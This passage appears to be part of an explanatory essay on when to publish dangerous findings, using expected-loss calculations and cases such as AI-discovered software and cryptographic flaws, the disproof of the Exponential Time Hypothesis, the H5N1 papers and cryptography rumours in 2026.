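The basic release threshold assumes that releasing a true claim does no harm. Let H be the harm from releasing a finding that is true, for example because criminals use it. As before, p is the probability that the finding is true, and L and W are the losses from releasing a false one and withholding a true one. The expected losses are now:

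- release: (1 − p)L + pH
- withhold: pW

Release is better only if (1 − p)L + pH < pW, which rearranges to (1 − p)L < p(W − H). The left side is never negative. If H is greater than W, the right side is negative, so no amount of evidence can justify full release. If H is smaller than W, release is still better when p is high enough, but the threshold rises from L/(L + W) to L/(L + W − H).

Suppose an AI system reports a way to take control of a common model of infusion pump, which drips drugs into hospital patients. If the report is false and the laboratory publishes it, hospitals stop using safe pumps, and the loss is 10. If the report is true and the laboratory withholds it, the pumps stay vulnerable and criminals may find the flaw themselves, so the loss from withholding, W, is 20. If the report is true and the laboratory publishes it, any criminal can learn of the flaw immediately, so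 the harm from publishing, H, is 100.

The laboratory could also tell only the manufacturer. A false report would waste 1 unit of the manufacturer's time. If the report is true, and we assume a 10% chance that the method leaks before the repair, the expected loss is 10.

| Expected loss | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | 55 | 91 | 99.1 |
| Say nothing | 10 | 18 | 19.8 |
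| Tell the manufacturer only | 5.5 | 9.1 | 9.9 |

As the evidence improves, the advantage of silence over publication grows, from 45 units at p = 0.5 to about 79 at p = 0.99. The advantage grows in this way whenever H is greater than L + W. If H is between W and L + W, better evidence reduces the advantage but never eliminates it.

Once the manufacturer has repaired the pumps, H might fall to 4. W might fall only to 12, because other manufacturers could be making the same mistake and would not hear about it. The threshold is then 10/(10 + 12 − 4), or 0.56, so a laboratory that is 90% sure should publish. If somebody can repair the flaw, the laboratory mainly has to decide whom to tell first and how long to wait. If nobody can, the laboratory may never be able to publish the finding in full.

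Publishing the claim but keeping the method private can be the best choice for a dangerous finding, because a hospital, for example, only needs to know which pumps to disconnect, not the exact steps an attacker would need. It is a poor choice when the worry is that the finding may be false.

### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this kind of danger in *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it.

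Bostrom distinguished several forms of information hazard. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb, even if nobody supplies the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing to one fact among many that are already available, so that an enemy learns where to look.

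For the infusion pump, the exact commands are a data hazard. The claim that somebody can control the pump from outside the hospital is an idea hazard, and publicly warning hospitals to unplug that model draws attention to the claim. Publishing the claim without the method therefore removes only the data hazard. The protection this gives depends on how hard the missing steps are to work out, and AI models are making that easier.

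### Private reports with a deadline

Computer security researchers have the most experience with such findings. Their usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainers, gives them a deadline to fix it, and then publishes. The deadline matters because a company that faces no publicity can leave a flaw unrepaired for years.

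The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally publishes software flaws 45 days after they are first reported. Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, allows maintainers 90 days to release a repair. If they do, the team waits another 30 days before giving technical details, so that users can install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days, because secrecy protects little by then and the victims need a warning.

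Google applies the 90-day rule to flaws found by its AI agent, Big Sleep. In 2024, one of the first flaws the agent found was in SQLite, a database program on most phones, and the developers repaired it the same day. In July 2025 Google also began a trial in which it announces, within a week of each report, which product is affected and when the deadline expires, but does not describe the flaw. The announcement creates a small attention hazard, but users know that a repair should be coming.

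Anthropic gives developers 90 days by default to fix a software flaw that Claude finds before disclosing it, and usually waits about 45 days after a fix to publish the details. People check each report before Anthropic sends it. For some flaws that it could not yet describe publicly, Anthropic published a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a document. Anyone who later sees the document can recalculate the hash and confirm that Anthropic had written the document by the time it published the hash.

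### When flaws outnumber repairs

These deadlines suit cases where people find flaws slowly. In April 2026 Anthropic tested a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and gave only selected organisations access to it, mainly so they could repair their software. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the model had found "thousands" of serious flaws in about a month, and 99% of them still needed attention. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Anthropic had not said how many of the flaws people had confirmed.

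Suppose a model finds 300 flaws a month and the maintainers can repair 100. A laboratory that keeps to its disclosure deadlines will publish about 200 unrepaired flaws a month once the first deadlines expire. If it waives the deadlines, the backlog grows by 200 a month, to 2,400 after a year, and anyone with a similar model can find the same flaws. Reporting the flaws more slowly would reduce the number of reports waiting for the maintainers, but it wouldn't make anyone safer.

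The laboratory would do better to report the most harmful flaws first, attach a tested fix to each, and help pay for the maintainers' time. It should also filter out false reports. The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, ended their bug bounty programme in January 2026 because AI-written reports of nonexistent flaws were taking up their time.

Attackers can also learn about a flaw from its repair by comparing the old and new versions of the program. They can then attack everyone who hasn't installed the new version. Faster repairs therefore help only if users install them quickly too.

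### Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption

A programmer can fix a mistake in a program, but if the mathematics behind an encryption scheme is weak, everyone who uses it has to switch to a different scheme. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced two mathematical weaknesses of this kind on 28 July.

The first finding concerns HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK is designed to resist quantum computers and is a candidate in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Experts had examined it for two years when Mythos Preview found, in about 60 hours, an attack that halves its effective key length. For the smallest version, the attack cuts the expected number of steps needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

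The second result is a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The weakened version scrambles a message in seven rounds instead of the full ten. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but it still requires the encrypted forms of 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, more than anyone could collect.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and gave the US government and companies advance copies of the results. In July it published both papers in full, with code that demonstrates the HAWK attack, and announced them on NIST's public mailing list at the same time. The formula supports full publication. H is close to zero because nobody uses HAWK yet, so criminals gain almost nothing from the attack. W is large because NIST might have adopted a weak scheme. A similar paper about a scheme that banks already used would have needed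 very different handling.

Mythos Preview took a week to find the AES attack, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in it, partly because they were not cryptographers. The HAWK attack was easier to verify because they could run it and see whether it recovered the key. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the two results differed greatly in quality.

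Anthropic ended its announcement by asking what researchers should do if a model breaks a system that people depend on. It said universities, governments and industry would have to work out the answer together, but proposed no procedure. Ninety days would be far too short to replace such a system. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* describes a US government memo on replacing encryption that quantum computers could break. The memo gives agencies until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on secret keys, until the end of 2031 to change those systems' digital signatures, and until 2035 for the rest. Even after these changes, anyone who had stored messages encrypted the old way could read them if they knew how to break that encryption.

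### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis raised the same worry about encryption, although OpenAI published it as a result in pure theory. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which consists of n switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The puzzle is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule.

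Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Better methods exist, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that every method must take exponential time in the worst case. Their hypothesis is that, for some fixed number δ above zero, no method can solve every puzzle in 2^(δn) steps. The claimed method from OpenAI's model has a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than n, which would make the hypothesis false. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than the paper, but one still strong enough to disprove the hypothesis.

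A method like this can be important in theory and useless in practice. Suppose it takes 2^(Cn/√log₂n) steps to solve a puzzle with n variables, where C is a constant. It beats brute force, which tries all 2ⁿ settings, only if √log₂n is greater than C, so n must exceed 2^(C²). If C were 182, the puzzle would need more than about 10⁹⁹⁷¹ variables, whereas the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The real threshold may be similar. Anthropic announced a nearly identical disproof a few hours after OpenAI, and *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's method beats brute force only above 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables.

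Anyone who guesses an encryption key can quickly check the guess. Problems with this property belong to a class called NP, and any of them can be rewritten as a 3-SAT puzzle. Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In?* (2022) explains that secure encryption would be impossible if every problem in NP had an efficient solution. The disproof shows much less than that, because a method can be faster than exponential and still take longer than the age of the universe. The best published methods for breaking RSA, which protects much internet traffic, are already faster than exponential, and RSA remains secure against them by using long keys.

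The hypothesis is about the hardest 3-SAT puzzles, while an encryption scheme needs nearly every key to be hard to find. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography* (2022) describes the essential ingredient as a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that such a function exists. Proving or disproving the hypothesis would not settle whether encryption is safe.

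Theorists felt the effects first. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said about 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

But other people can build on a harmless theorem. On 21 November, less than four weeks after the release, *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) used the new method to derive an attack on some encryption schemes meant to resist quantum computers. The title page lists ChatGPT as the author, "with a lot of prompting" from Smart, a cryptographer. The paper states that the attack is not practical and that no journal has reviewed the work. A hazard review of a theorem should therefore consider what a capable model could derive from it in a month, as well as the harm the theorem could do by itself.

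OpenAI's review may not have been thorough. Twyman's *Another AI Breakthrough* says the company's science lead reportedly confirmed that the result had been checked and did not break existing encryption. This is weak evidence, because Twyman took his explanation from Claude, and it doesn't say who did the check or which systems they examined.

Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that OpenAI's model found the proof on 16 October, and that the outside experts Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT spent the ten days before the announcement making it more readable. They wrote that nobody should take their involvement as certification and asked OpenAI for all its raw data, according to ENTER.CO's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. OpenAI agreed to publish the data.

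OpenAI put the paper and the Lean code online on the day of the announcement (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). Publishing was probably right, since the danger was remote and theorists needed the result. Withholding it would have achieved little because Anthropic had the same proof. But a company that has checked a theorem for danger could still publish a paragraph saying what it checked. In early December, Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* still described the two disproofs as claims.

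### Dangerous biology

A dangerous finding in biology may be usable at once, and nobody can send out a repair for the human body as maintainers can for software. The dangers from mathematics, by contrast, have so far been distant.

The classic dispute was over H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread from person to person. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each submitted a paper on versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In December a US government advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work.

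Many flu researchers objected that they needed those details to recognise a dangerous virus if one appeared in nature. There was no system for sharing the details only with people who had a good reason to see them, and laws on exports and freedom of information made one hard to set up quickly. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication after a delay. In March, the advisory board read revised versions of the papers and reversed its position, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both papers were published in full by the end of June.

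Hardly anyone in this dispute doubted the results. The two sides disagreed about the danger of an accident or attack (H) and the value of the details to people who watch for epidemics (W), and more experiments of the same kind could not have settled that disagreement.

Since then, US policy has mostly tried to control which experiments are done. An executive order of May 2025 covers "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make a germ more harmful or better at spreading. It ended federal funding for such work in countries with poor oversight and suspended the rest until a new policy was ready. The White House science office had 120 days to write that policy and missed the deadline. A directive from 1985 still leaves the findings of fundamental research unrestricted unless the government classifies them.

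This leaves a gap for AI-generated findings, because a private company may have no federal grant to lose and its model may produce a dangerous result without any experiment. The order called for a plan to cover research done without federal money, but in the meantime the company largely decides for itself how to handle such a result.

A paper published in *Science* in October 2025 shows what the 2012 compromise might have looked like. Wittmann and colleagues, from Microsoft and several partner organisations, studied the safety checks at companies that make DNA to order. They told the companies privately what they had found and helped them improve the checks before publishing. The paper is public, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit, holds the sensitive data and some of the code.

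Researchers who want this material must say who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts considers each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that restricts how they use and share what they receive. More hazardous tiers of material have stricter conditions, and the organisation can relax them if the danger lessens.

Managed access has weaknesses. An approved researcher can leak a file, and a good scientist at an unknown institution may struggle to convince a committee. The day before OpenAI released its disproof, the mathematicians' advisory group warned companies against sharing results first with chosen reviewers, because this gives people unequal access. That is a good objection for an ordinary theorem, but access to a dangerous finding is meant to be unequal, and the question is whether someone independent decides who gets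 it.

### Objections to secrecy

Critics of secrecy argue that somebody else will soon find the same thing, and there is good evidence for this. OpenAI and Anthropic reached their disproofs on the same day, which Impagliazzo called a complete shock. A discovery does not always require a leading laboratory. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Olejnik and Naskrecki, 2026) describes how two outside researchers used AI agents to find faults in eight published cryptographic designs. The agents produced many ideas, most of them wrong, and the researchers kept only those that passed an exact test. In July 2025 Google said that Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite that only attackers had known about.

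The more a public warning would help those at risk, the less likely rediscovery has to be before secrecy becomes pointless. In the infusion pump example, W was 20. Suppose 5 of those units are harm to hospitals that could have protected themselves, and the other 15 come from a 15% chance that criminals find the flaw anyway. If r is that chance, W = 5 + 100r. Publication can beat silence only if W is greater than H, which is 100, so rediscovery would have to be almost certain (r > 0.95). If the hospitals stood to gain 60 units from a public warning instead of 5, the chance of rediscovery would only have to exceed 40%.

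The chance of rediscovery also rises with time. A flaw that criminals are unlikely to find this month may be easy to find next year with a better model. A short delay for repairs is therefore easier to justify than permanent secrecy.

Another objection is that defenders need the finding. Green thought the July results were well timed because NIST was still choosing new schemes, and Willison quotes him as saying there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis". People trust a scheme more when attacks on it fail, so reports of failed attacks are useful too. Cryptographers have asked AI companies to say which systems their models failed to break and how much effort went into trying. Companies can usually publish this safely, although a list of unbroken systems also hints at which ones the models broke.

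Defenders need different information. The manufacturer needs the method to repair the pump, while hospitals need only the warning. Coordinated disclosure works because it gives each group what it needs, but small organisations that are not usually included tend to hear last.

Secrecy can also hide mistakes, including those about how dangerous a finding is. Early reports made the H5N1 viruses sound deadlier than they were. The advisory board changed its mind partly because Fouchier explained in his revised paper that ferrets did not die when they caught his virus through the air. A company may even benefit from an exaggerated danger, since a model with frightening abilities sounds valuable. A finding that a company withholds as too dangerous therefore needs an outside check at least as much as one it publishes.

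### Weak evidence for a dangerous claim

An outside check means telling more people, which is hardest to justify when the claim is probably false. Suppose a model produces a possible method for breaking RSA, and the laboratory thinks there is a 1% chance that it works. If it does work, the loss is 2,000 units if nobody prepares and 10,000 if the method leaks. If it doesn't work but the claim leaks, the panic causes a loss of 100. Each person told has a 2% chance of leaking it.

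| Who checks | Chance of a leak | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 0.01 × 2,000 = 20 |
| 2 experts | 4% | 0.04 × (0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 10,000) ≈ 8 |
| 21 experts | 35% | 0.35 × (0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 10,000) ≈ 69 |

This assumes that the experts reach the right answer and that, if the claim is true, their warning prevents the loss of 2,000. Asking no one to check the claim is much worse than asking a few experts, but better than asking many. The laboratory should start with two experts and tell more only if they can't refute it.

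A scare in November 2026 shows how checking a claim can spread it. On 16 November Anthropic privately shared results on lattice cryptography with several cryptographers. It also sent drafts to the US government. NIST's main standards for resisting quantum computers, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

Nine days later Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that he was virtually certain AI laboratories were sitting on one or more "bombshells", but much less sure what they were, as ENTER.CO's *La "bomba" de la IA que podría romper el cifrado de internet* reports. *Nature* covered the rumours the next day. Then a new Cryptography Incident Review Group, with 21 eminent members, put up a website promising a statement. Tangermann (2026), in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*, reports that an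 Anthropic engineer shared the link and that Elon Musk said he had heard a laboratory had cracked RSA-2048, a common form of RSA. On 30 November Germany's cybersecurity agency said it was examining that claim, and two members of Congress asked for a classified briefing.

Anthropic published four papers that evening, none related to RSA. One described a quantum method for solving some lattice problems. Its running time grows much more slowly than that of earlier methods as n, one measure of the lattice, increases. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that NIST's standards keep n fixed at 256 and gain strength in another way, so this advantage does not apply to them. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. The other papers mostly strengthened the case for a simpler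 kind of lattice. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), three independent researchers called the attack completely impractical.

So a private review of a harmless result had produced a public panic about a different and much worse one. *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* (Metz) reports that Anthropic's stock price rose 15% amid the rumours. The rumours may not have caused the rise, but it meant the company had no financial reason to hurry. Knodel (2026) praised the review group in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, but noted that announcing it had, ironically, fed the speculation. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer with an advance copy, had himself told the public that major cryptocurrencies were safe. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes him asking afterwards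 why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left the reassurance to "random folks like me".

Anthropic said it had tested the attack and found that it could not threaten systems in use. It could have announced that much as soon as the rumours spread, without revealing the method. But if a company always reassures people about harmless findings, they will infer that a finding it stays silent about is dangerous. A review group could avoid this by publishing a short statement on a fixed date every month, whether or not it had anything to report.

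Partial secrets also leak in ways their keepers do not expect. Charles Hoskinson, one of those who knew about the lattice result, posted a hash of the main paper's title to prove later that he had known it. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Michael DeBono then used two AI models to generate plausible titles until one matched the hash. Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long random string to the title before hashing it, because nobody could have guessed the string.

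For some claims, the laboratory can test whether a method works without showing it to anyone. RSA encryption depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make a very large number. A government agency could send the laboratory a new number of this kind and ask for its factors. The agency could check the answer with one multiplication and would learn nothing about the method. The lattice attack would fail any such test because no one could run it, and that failure would be good evidence that the danger was not immediate.

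Google went further in spring 2026, when it found a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break another common form of encryption. As the blogger extrasmall0 describes in *The Proof They Couldn't Publish*, Google published a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical technique for showing that something exists without revealing it. Readers could confirm that Google had a suitable design for the quantum computer's program but could not copy it. However, an attacker still learns that the more efficient method exists and is worth looking for.
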